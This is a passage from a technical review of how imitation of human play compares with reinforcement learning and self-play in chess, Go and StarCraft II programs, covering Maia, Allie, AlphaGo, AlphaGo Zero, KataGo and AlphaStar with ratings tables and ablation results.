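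Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured strength from 7,483 blitz games on Lichess between their programs and 2,412 people. They also entered Maia, using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. The table gives each program's performance rating, which is the rating that would explain its results against those opponents.

| Program | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
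|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling moves at the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always playing its top move at a 2500 setting | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, sampling setting plus 50 rollouts per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, sampling setting plus more rollouts where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Maia played better than the people it copied. Against opponents rated 1100, it performed about 150 points above them. Against the strongest opponents, it had to use its 1900 network, which performed at 2138. That figure is uncertain because Maia scored only 12.5% against players above 2400, although a player rated 1900 would be expected to score about 3% against one rated 2500. The result fits the majority-vote effect described in *Transcendence*, since the original Maia networks output their most likely move.

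Allie's results depend on the level. When it samples moves from its probabilities, it should play about as well as the people it imitates. It did so at 1100, with a performance of 1134, but it fell 364 points short at 2500. Always playing the top move recovered 124 of those points and still left it well below the players it was imitating. (Its 1799 against players rated 1100 is hard to interpret. A lead of 699 points corresponds to a score of about 98%, and a program that wins nearly every game could be far stronger than its performance rating.)

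Strong players' games are scarcer, which could explain part of the shortfall. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that the number of available human games limits Allie more than its network size does. But search nearly eliminated the gap without new data. Allie's value estimates, like its move probabilities, come only from human games. With an average of 50 rollouts per move, and more in positions where a person would think for longer, it performed at 2528 against players rated 2500. The human games evidently contained enough information for play at that level once the program could look ahead, so the version without search seems to have lacked calculation more than knowledge of good moves.

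Search raised Allie's performance against players rated 2500 by 392 points but its overall move-prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, from 55.7% to 55.9%. Search improved prediction mainly for players rated 2300 and above, so the overall figure understates the gain for that group.

### Imitating a stronger teacher

An imitator can learn from a chess engine instead of from people. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million Lichess games but ignored the players' moves. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. During play, it evaluates each legal move once and picks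 the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

This program earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Allie's best performance without search on the same site was 2260, but the first number is a rating and the second measures performance against a single group of opponents. Both programs are large transformers that learned from Lichess positions, and Allie is the larger. They differ mainly in the source of their training labels and the information those labels contain.

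Stockfish's estimates give a learner information that game records lack, because they cover the bad moves in each position as well as the good ones. The network can therefore learn which moves are blunders. The positions come from games between ordinary players, who make many mistakes, and Stockfish evaluates the replies that exploit those mistakes.

The transformer was still much weaker than Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate. Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer was rated 2299, while Stockfish, using the same 50 milliseconds per move as for the training data, was rated 2713. An internal tournament gave almost the same gap, 2299 against 2711. By the Elo formula, the transformer would score about 9% against Stockfish. Its 2895 rating can't be used for this comparison because it came from games against people, and its rating against bots was 596 points lower. The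 2895 also can't be compared with the 3652 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes for Stockfish, because that figure comes from a computer chess list with a different scale.

Making the network larger narrowed the gap by less and less. In the tournament, versions with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may need a better network design or training method instead of more parameters.

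Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network to predict the choices Leela's search made in self-play games. On a scale that fixes the 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299, the network rated 2374 when it played its most likely move and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move first. Maia-3 uses the same basic design, so the design can support either human-like prediction or strong play, depending on which player it is trained to imitate.

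They also suggest that the teacher's strength matters far more than its type of network, because students reached almost identical strength whether the teacher used a convolutional network or a transformer like their own. This result shows that the teacher's type of network mattered little, but it doesn't measure the effect of a stronger teacher. Together with the results for Allie and for Ruoss and colleagues' program, it still supports the view that the ceiling on imitation depends on the teacher's strength. How close a student gets to that ceiling also depends on its own network.

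### The missing RL counterparts

Unlike AlphaStar's imitation-only version, none of these imitators has an RL-trained counterpart with the same network, so these results don't show how much RL would have added.

Maia comes closest among the chess programs, since it adapts Leela's network design and each of its networks trained on as many games as Leela needed to become superhuman. But unlike Leela, Maia plays without search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also kept its networks small, partly to save computation. They found that a much larger network predicted human moves only slightly better, but they didn't test whether it played better.

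Ruoss and colleagues include networks from RL programs in their tournament, with the search removed. AlphaZero's policy network rated 1777 and its value network 1992. Leela's rated 2292 and 2418, and the nearest imitator, the transformer, fell between them at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from these comparisons because the programs differ in so many ways. AlphaZero's network had only 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the transformer, and both RL programs had access to the full history of the game. Their developers had also designed the networks to work with search. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero rose to 2470 and Leela to 2858.

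That tournament also had no player trained on human moves, because its transformer learned from Stockfish. A program that imitates people may play poorly because of the moves it copied, but also because it has too little data, too small a network or no search.

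## Controlled comparisons in Go

An experiment that isolates the effect of human moves has to change the training signal while keeping data, network size and search the same. DeepMind came close to this twice in Go. In 2016, it trained a network on human games and then continued training it by self-play. In 2017, it trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and one by self-play from random weights, and combined each with search.

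### AlphaGo's policy network before and after self-play

AlphaGo's imitation stage used games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the KGS server. Silver and colleagues kept a million of the 29.4 million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer network on the rest, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. Training ran for 340 million steps of 16 positions each, so each position came up about 190 times, counting its rotations and reflections. The trained network predicted 57.0% of the moves in the test set.

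The 57.0% figure comes from a large, slow version of the network that averages its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The version that played Fan Hui was smaller and predicted 55.4%. The slow version won 69% of games against the smaller one when neither used search, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search. Each of its evaluations took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

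For the RL stage, Silver and colleagues copied the imitator's weights into a second network of the same structure. They added the current version to the pool of opponents every 64,000 games, and the whole stage took one day on the same number of GPUs. In a second run, they got a small improvement by replacing the game result z in the training rule with z − v(s), where v(s) is the value network's estimate for the position. With this change, a win from a position the value network already rated as won changes the weights very little.

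The RL network beat the supervised network in more than 80% of their games. By the Elo formula, an 80% score corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 241 \text{ points}$$

This is a fairly clean measurement, since the two networks share a structure and starting weights and neither used search. After 190 passes through the data, another day of imitation would probably have added little.

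It is less clear from this result what the RL network learned. That network sampled its moves from its output probabilities. If the supervised network did the same, RL could have won games just by concentrating probability on the moves the supervised network already ranked first, which is what lowering the sampling temperature does. A match against the supervised network playing only its top move would have settled this, but Silver and colleagues do not report one.

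"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" compares the RL network's 85% win rate against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move, with the 11% achieved by Maddison and colleagues' imitator. That comparison makes RL look more important than it was. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's own supervised network won 55% of its games against Pachi at 400,000 simulations, so most of the improvement from 11% to 85% may have come from better imitation. The exact share is unknown because the Pachi settings differed.

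### Why the weaker network guided the search better

Silver and colleagues tested each network in AlphaGo's search and found that the supervised one worked better, although it lost to the RL network in direct play. They suggest that people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL optimises for the single best one.

In AlphaGo's search, a move's exploration bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy gives the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. Suppose moves A and B have the same average result, and an RL policy gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. B's bonus overtakes A's only after about 95 visits to A. If a supervised policy gives them 0.5 and 0.2, B gets its first visit after two visits to A. The same delay recurs at every position deeper in the tree. If B is the better move, a search with the RL policy may run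 out of time before identifying it.

The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues introduce it with "presumably". They give no figure for the difference and do not report whether flattening the RL network's probabilities would have removed it.

The value network showed the opposite pattern, evaluating positions better when it learned from the RL policy's games than from the supervised policy's games. To make each training example, the program picked a random turn U. The supervised network played the moves before U, the program made one random legal move, and the RL network played both sides to the end. The program then added the position after the random move to the data, along with the final result. The human-like and random moves made the positions varied, while the RL network made the results more reliable, since the final result is a poor guide to which side was ahead if the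 players are likely to lose winning positions.

The finished AlphaGo therefore never used its RL policy during a game. Self-play influenced its moves through the value network, which still depended on human games because the RL policy was first trained to imitate human moves and the supervised network chose the opening moves of the value network's training games.

### What self-play added to the full program

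Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. Each version had 5 seconds per move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions without the policy network used a simpler policy, based on local patterns, in their search.

| Source of move probabilities | Evaluation of positions | GPUs for policy and value | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | None | 0 and 0 | 1517 |
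| Local patterns | Rollouts | 0 and 0 | 1457 |
| Local patterns | Value network | 0 and 8 | 1655 |
| Local patterns | Value network and rollouts | 0 and 8 | 2077 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2 and 6 | 2177 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 8 and 0 | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2 and 6 | 2890 |

The policy network in this table is the supervised one, including in the version without search. The version rated 2416 is the most useful for judging imitation because it learned only from human play. Its policy network was trained on the KGS games, and the fast policy used in its rollouts was trained on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. With search, it rated 899 points above the policy network alone and well above Crazy Stone, a commercial program rated 1929 that had reached 6 dan on KGS. It was nearly 500 points below Fan Hui, who was rated 2908.

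Adding the value network closed almost all of that gap. The full program was rated 474 points higher than the version with rollouts alone and won 95% of the games between them. This comparison is the closest the 2016 paper comes to measuring what self-play contributed to AlphaGo as a whole.

The version without a value network ran its policy on eight GPUs instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value network, whose contribution could be larger than 474 points. RL's share of the 474 points is also unknown, because a value network trained on the supervised policy's games would have helped too, and Silver and colleagues say only that it was worse, not by how much.

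Human games probably mattered more than self-play to this version of AlphaGo. Replacing the local patterns with the policy network, which was trained on human games, raised the rating of the program with both the value network and rollouts by 813 points. Removing the value network, which was trained on self-play games, from the full program lowered its rating by 474 points.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, relied more on self-play. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with search, instead of games between policy networks playing without search, and DeepMind repeated this procedure several times. David Silver, who led the project, wrote in a 2017 online Q&A that before the match AlphaGo had "delusions", in which it misjudged a position for many moves in a row. He wrote that the team was tempted to add more Go knowledge but had the most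 success by removing knowledge and relying more on RL.

### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero puts the search inside the training loop, where it supplies the move probabilities that the network learns to imitate. The procedure in Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper runs as follows:

1. Start from a network with random weights, which outputs move probabilities p and a value v.
2. Let the best network so far play 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations for every move.
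3. For each position, store the share of visits that each move received, π, and later the result of the game, z.
4. Train the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, with the loss given earlier, which pulls p towards π and v towards z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, play 400 games between the new network and the best one. If the new network wins more than 55%, it becomes the best one and generates the next games.

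Suppose that the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search starts with A, finds that it leads to trouble and ends with 400 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C. The target π is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the policy part of the loss is

$$-(0.25\log 0.6 + 0.70\log 0.3 + 0.05\log 0.1) \approx 1.09$$

The lowest possible value is about 0.75, when p equals π. A training step raises the network's score for B in proportion to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and lowers the scores for A and C in proportion to 0.35 and 0.05. The result of the game affects only the value output. If v was 0.2 and the player lost (z = −1), the value part of the loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

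The search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it because it evaluates positions several moves ahead. Training then teaches the network to immediately recommend the moves that took the search 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better recommendations. The search thus supplies the improved policy, and the results of its games supply the values.

The program also needs to try moves it does not yet favour. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits in the search. At the root of each search, a quarter of every move's prior probability comes from random noise, so even a move that would otherwise have almost no probability may get a visit.

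AlphaGo Zero progressed steadily without a pool of old opponents, which is surprising because pure self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. David Silver wrote that DeepMind's first attempts to learn entirely from self-play had been "quite unstable". He credited the steady progress to the search, which improves the policy by a large step each time, and the network then only has to copy the result.

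Thomas Anthony, who had developed a nearly identical method called Expert Iteration, gave a fuller explanation in the same discussion. If the current policy plays badly in some position, ordinary RL can learn to steer towards that position for easy wins. A search that looks towards it will usually find the right reply first, so the weakness disappears before the network learns to exploit it. Anthony had also removed some other possible causes of the stability. His program still learned steadily when he rebuilt the training data from scratch at every iteration, and it did not need the added noise or the board reflections. He did not report a run without search, which would have tested his explanation directly.

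DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games and used a network of 20 residual blocks, each a small group of layers. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72, using 4 of Google's TPU chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The second run used 40 blocks and lasted 40 days and 29 million games.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is a poor measure of the value of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a separate network as a control.

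### An identical network trained on human games

The control network had the same 20-block design and loss function as the first AlphaGo Zero, but it was trained to predict human moves from KGS games instead of the move probabilities from AlphaGo Zero's search. After three days of training, it predicted 60.4% of moves in KGS test games, more than any earlier network. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

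Silver and colleagues also tested the networks on professional games that none of them had trained on:

| | Human games, 20 blocks | Self-play, 20 blocks | Self-play, 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues write that it was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their table of errors shows that the self-play networks predicted them more accurately. On this scale, a network that rated every game as even would have an error of 0.25, so the self-play networks extracted considerably more information from each position. The human-trained network had not been trained on games by these professionals.

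The self-play and supervised versions used the same network design, and the self-play version still won, so the design alone cannot explain AlphaGo Zero's strength. David Silver later said that the supervised-only approach had achieved "a surprisingly high performance", but that RL was needed to go far beyond human level.

Even so, the two runs differed in other ways besides whether a human or a program chose the moves. The KGS players were amateurs, and the dataset had only about 160,000 of their games. At an even pace, AlphaGo Zero would have generated about 1.6 million games in its first day. Training on human records also treats one move as correct and all others as wrong, while the search gives a graded preference over several moves. To avoid overfitting, Silver and colleagues gave the value part of the loss a weight of only 0.01 in the human-trained network. AlphaGo Zero's search has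 no rollouts to compensate for a poor value estimate, so one would have badly weakened the human-trained network's play.

These differences don't make the comparison unfair, because nobody has millions of human games with every alternative move graded, and being able to produce such data is one of the main advantages of self-play. The result shows that self-play was the better way to train this network, but not how much of the advantage came from stronger moves, richer targets or more data.

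In the paper's test of network designs, the networks also learned by imitation, but from 2 million games played by AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman program. A match between that test's 20-block network and the one trained on KGS games would have shown how much imitation learning gains from a stronger player's games. The paper reports no such match.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play. The move predictions are weak evidence for this. AlphaGo Zero's network never saw a human game but still chose the professional's move about half the time, so its play has much in common with that of professionals. The 6 dan player in Maddison and colleagues' study matched 52% of the moves he tried to predict, though in different games.

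The program learned some skills in a different order from people. After three hours, it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. It learned to read ladders, which people learn about in their first lessons, only much later. According to David Silver, early in training it would sometimes play a ladder out across the whole board despite a sophisticated understanding of everything else. It also found several standard corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals use, then dropped some of them for previously unknown variations.

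### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master

The control did no RL after its imitation stage, so it can't show whether human games harm a program that goes on to self-play. The closest evidence comes from AlphaGo Master. This version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around New Year 2017, and that May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. According to Silver and colleagues, Master used the same network design, RL method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with supervised learning from human data.

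In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, the 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master had 4,858. That 327-point gap gives Zero an expected score of 87%. In a separate 100-game match with two hours per player, Zero beat Master 89 to 11. The two results agree well, so there is little doubt that Zero was the stronger program.

The reason is much less certain, because the human start was only one of several differences:

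- Master received the handcrafted inputs of the earlier versions, such as whether a ladder would succeed. Zero saw only the stones, the recent history of the board and whose turn it was.
- Master still used rollouts as well as its value network.
- Zero trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues do not report how long Master trained, how many games it played or which of the two network sizes it had.

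It isn't clear which program these differences favoured overall. Handcrafted inputs helped the 2016 policy network, and rollouts added over 700 points to the 2016 program, so they might have favoured Master. With a much better value network, though, rollouts by a weak policy could have made evaluations worse. Longer training would have favoured Zero. The harm from human data could therefore be larger or smaller than the 327-point gap, and there may have been no harm at all.

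It is also unclear how directly Master learned from people. Andy Okun reported from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen in May 2017 that the version that beat Ke Jie had trained entirely on games that earlier AlphaGo versions played against themselves. David Silver told the audience there that these were the best data available. The later paper, however, describes Master as starting from human data. The accounts could both be true if Master's human knowledge came mostly through its predecessors, which had begun by imitating people. In that case, the match compared a program that had human-trained predecessors with one that had none.

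Matches between programs from the same family are also a poor measure of strength. David Silver warned that self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at defeating weaker versions of itself. He was discussing handicap games, in which each major version up to Master could give its predecessor three extra stones, but the warning also applies to the 89–11 score. Human opponents can't provide an independent check because Master already beat them every time.

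DeepMind's public account was more confident. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method is more powerful than earlier ones because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), similarly wrote that RL programs can do much better than programs that rely on human expertise. The control supports Singh's claim if relying on human expertise means pure imitation. For a program that starts with imitation and continues with RL, the evidence shows only that human games are unnecessary in Go, not that they get in the way.

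Settling the stronger claim would require training a second AlphaGo Zero, starting from the supervised control, and continuing both runs until their ratings levelled off. DeepMind stopped the original Zero run before that point. When a questioner pointed out that its rating was still rising after 40 days, David Silver replied that stopping had been a matter of "people and resources and priorities".

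One earlier result counts against the idea that human data limits a program to human habits. In the second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective for the match's tenth anniversary, presents the move as proof that the system could go beyond mimicking human experts. This version of AlphaGo had started from human games and still used a policy network to choose which moves to examine. A single move can't show how often such a program misses good ideas, but it does show that starting from human games doesn't necessarily prevent a program from finding them.

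### AlphaZero, KataGo and the cost of leaving out human games

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi as well as Go. According to Hassabis, the program started with only the rules and within hours played chess better than the best people and the best specialised programs of the time. That makes it unlikely that AlphaGo Zero succeeded because of some peculiarity of Go. But AlphaZero had no otherwise identical version that started from human games, so it adds nothing to the comparison between AlphaGo Zero and Master.

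AlphaZero's training times sound short because it used thousands of chips. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that it needed four hours of training to beat Stockfish in chess, less than two to pass the shogi program Elmo and eight to beat AlphaGo Lee in Go. Its self-play games ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, and another 64 newer chips handled training. If all 5,000 ran for the full eight hours, one chip would need over four and a half years to do the same work. The article also reported an argument by Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, that DeepMind had set up the chess match in its own favour. Even if he is right about the margin over Stockfish, AlphaZero still learned chess without human games.

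KataGo, an open-source Go program, later sharply reduced the computation required. It also trains from scratch, without existing games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier open-source program, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. That was about a fiftieth of the computation used to train ELF OpenGo and, on a conservative estimate, less than a tenth of what Leela Zero used over several years of distributed training. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, although attackers later found strategies that beat it.

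KataGo's training took about 510 GPU-days in total, while AlphaGo's imitation stage alone took about 1,050. KataGo's chips were newer and faster, so these figures overstate the difference, but they still show that a Go developer now gains little by starting from human games. Even in DeepMind's first run, the control trained on human games led for less than a day.

Human games were more useful in 2015 because self-play methods were worse. AlphaGo's RL stage learned from one result per game and started with a network that already played well. Starting from random weights, the same method would have had to identify which of a few hundred nearly random moves had decided each game. David Silver called learning entirely from self-play an open problem at the time, and Julian Schrittwieser, another developer, said that lessons from all the earlier versions went into AlphaGo Zero. Although AlphaGo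 Zero needed no human games, its designers had worked for years on programs that did.

### Human players after AlphaGo

Professionals soon began to learn from the programs. In October 2017, David Silver reported that some professionals were playing joseki AlphaGo had invented. That December, DeepMind released a teaching tool based on Master, which estimates the chances of winning after 6,000 openings taken from 230,000 human games.

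Professionals now study programs trained by self-play, which complicates any attempt to repeat DeepMind's 2017 control. The KGS games that DeepMind used in 2016 recorded what people had worked out for themselves. Recent professional games also contain ideas from self-play, so a network trained to imitate them would learn partly from AlphaGo's successors. If that network played better than DeepMind's control, the improvement might come as much from those programs as from human expertise.

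## Ladder games and ablations in StarCraft II

Human games were unnecessary for training in Go, but when DeepMind left them out of a small-scale version of AlphaStar's training, the agent could hardly play StarCraft II. DeepMind also rated AlphaStar in games against people before and after its RL stage, and the change in rating is a fairly direct measure of what RL added to imitation.

### AlphaStar after imitation

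StarCraft II players command one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate AlphaStar policy for each race. They first trained the policies on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500 MMR, then fine-tuned them on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. When both sides played Protoss, AlphaStar beat the game's own Elite bot 87% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards.

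DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a January blog post about an earlier version of the program, places that bot around the human gold league, the third-lowest of seven. On Battle.net, the game's online ladder, the fine-tuned policies reached 3,947 MMR with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg. Their average of 3,699 is better than 84% of players. But the training replays came from the top 22% of players, so AlphaStar outranked only about a quarter of that group. Its average was also 2,500 points below the rating of the weakest winners in the fine-tuning set.

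Most of this gap must come from limits on what the network could learn by imitating the replays, not from the network itself or the playing conditions. After RL, the same network averaged more than 6,000 MMR with the same kind of camera view, reaction delays and limit on actions.

Part of the problem is that the policy learns from a mixture of teachers. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloned policy as "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset", even though its network received each player's MMR as an input and played with that input set to the maximum. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the imitator's win rate from 84% to 88% against the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat. *Transcendence* explains gains of this kind as a vote among the teachers.

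Training only on the best players made the program worse. Mathieu and colleagues compared four ways of selecting the data, counting each player's side of a game separately and testing against the same bot:

| Main training data | Sides of games | Fine-tuning data | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
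| Players above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins above 6,200 | 89% |

There are too few games by top players to train a StarCraft network from scratch, but those games help a network that has already learned from weaker players. When the number of games is about the same, stronger players' games produce a better imitator. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained StarCraft Commander (SCC), a Terran program modelled on AlphaStar. The version trained on 17,173 replays by players above 5,300 MMR won up to 85% of games against the Elite bot, about ten percentage points more than a version trained on 15,579 replays by players above 4,300.

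Adding more games of the same quality helped surprisingly little. SCC's peak win rate was just above 70% whether it trained on 4,638, 15,579 or 105,034 replays. Mathieu and colleagues likewise found that a tenth of their data gave nearly the same result as all of it. Changes to the training raised both plateaus, so neither was the limit of what imitation could achieve. SCC got more from its largest data set with a larger batch size (the number of examples per training step). When Mathieu and colleagues doubled the training, the version of their network that used a transformer as its memory improved from 85% to 89%, while the version without memory had stopped improving. Win rates against a gold-level bot are also a poor measure of the differences between strong imitators.

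Small errors have more time to add up in StarCraft II than in Go because a game involves thousands of actions. Wang and colleagues compared 400 games that SCC's imitator played against itself with 400 human games. The imitator built about as many command centres, workers and barracks as the humans did, so it had copied their broad plans well. Its weaknesses were probably in timing, fighting or reacting to the opponent, which these totals don't measure.

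### Cycles and league training

An agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle among strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* attributes these cycles to forgetting. Each new agent beats the previous one, so training appears to be working, but the agents forget how to beat strategies they no longer face.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of those versions converges to minimax play. But most past versions are weak, and an agent learns little from opponents it already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), in which agent A meets past player B with probability

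$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The usual choice of f is (1 − x)^p, where x is A's win rate and a larger p puts more weight on difficult opponents. Suppose A beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays the three in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. An opponent that A always beats gets no games. If most opponents are too strong, A would learn little from constant defeats, so PFSP has a second setting, f = x(1 − x), that favours evenly matched opponents. With this setting, A would play the same three opponents in 18%, 50% and 32% of its games.

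The AlphaStar league had three types of agent, all of which started as imitators:

- Main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on PFSP against all past players. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, train to beat the current main agents. Their strategies may lose to everyone else. If an exploiter wins too rarely to learn much, it practises on earlier versions of the main agents.
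- League exploiters, two for each race, use PFSP to find strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The league regularly added frozen copies of its agents as new players. After adding a copy of a main exploiter, it reset that agent to the human imitator's weights. It did the same for league exploiters with a probability of 25%. A reset exploiter could then find a different weakness instead of refining its last attack, and the resets kept bringing human play back into the league throughout training. The full run lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's TPU chips for each of the 12 agents, and produced almost 900 players.

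Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles among those players that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, player A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. These cycles made up about one in 40 of all possible trios. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat older ones.

A smaller experiment without exploiters also compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

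| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, but on average it lost more than half its games against the earlier version it did worst against. Elo can hide such a weakness because it averages over opponents. Self-play produced most of the agent's strength, and adding prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) mostly made it more reliable.

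Main agents trained without exploiters had a rating of 1,540, compared with 1,693 when the league included main exploiters and 1,824 when it also included league exploiters. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so the test may have favoured agents that had practised against exploiters. But AlphaStar was going to face people who invent unusual attacks, so it was reasonable to test agents against exploiters.

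### Ratings after 44 days

AlphaStar's final policies were in Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races:

| Race | MMR after imitation | MMR after league training | Gain | Final games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 | 18 of 30 |

Each imitator played 30 games from a new, unranked account on the European ladder. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which of their games were against it. Matchmaking chose the opponents, and the games took place on four of the seven maps then in use. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation and chose when to make the next one, on average after 370 milliseconds.

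A midpoint version, after 27 days of league training, played 60 games per race and ranked in the top 0.5% of players, which corresponds to about 5,500 MMR. Most of the total gain had therefore come by then. The final version started from ratings near the midpoint version's and played another 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues worked out its rating from a formula supplied by Blizzard, the game's publisher. In simplified form, a player who leads by d points wins with probability

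$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{568}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 568-point lead gives 84%. The average gain from RL was 2,353 points, which would leave the imitator with roughly one win in 60,000 games against the final version. That figure stretches the formula far beyond anything a test could confirm, but the gain is unmistakable. The differences between the races are less certain. By the same formula, a rating based on 30 games has a standard error of at least 130 points, so chance could account for much of the gap between, say, Terran and Zerg.

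These gains measure the combined effect of RL, league training and the continued use of human data, not the effect of RL alone. Opponents also had little chance to study AlphaStar under these conditions, so the ratings don't show how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

The earlier AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each in December 2018. Those matches were an easier test than the ladder games. According to DeepMind's January post, AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally plays Zerg. It could see the details of all visible units without moving a camera, and its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A prototype that had to move a camera, trained for only seven days, lost to MaNa. The ladder version had stricter limits and more general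 skills, so its ratings are better evidence than the 10–0 result.

### The human-data ablation

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar's RL stage relied on human data by training versions that used it in progressively more ways. The ratings are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in Very Easy bot 418 and the Elite bot 603.

| Version | Elo | Change |
|---|---|---|
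| RL without human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only | 936 | |
| RL that starts from the imitator | 1,020 | +84 over imitation |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with sampled human build orders | 1,540 | +140 |

The version without human data was far weaker than the Very Easy bot. Similarly, Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2017 that agents trained with standard RL methods reached novice level in small practice tasks but made no significant progress in the full game. Random actions hardly ever produce a working economy and army, so the reward for winning provides little information about which actions were useful.

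Starting from the imitator solves that problem, because the agent can already build a base and attack. Yet RL improved this version by only 84 points, probably because it narrowed the agent's play too quickly. For example, an imitator might build an air force in 20% of its games but lose most of them because it handles the units badly. If RL then cuts that share to 1%, only about ten of the next 1,000 games offer any practice with aircraft. DeepMind's October post describes this vicious circle, in which strategies that take longer to master seem less and less effective because the agent abandons them.

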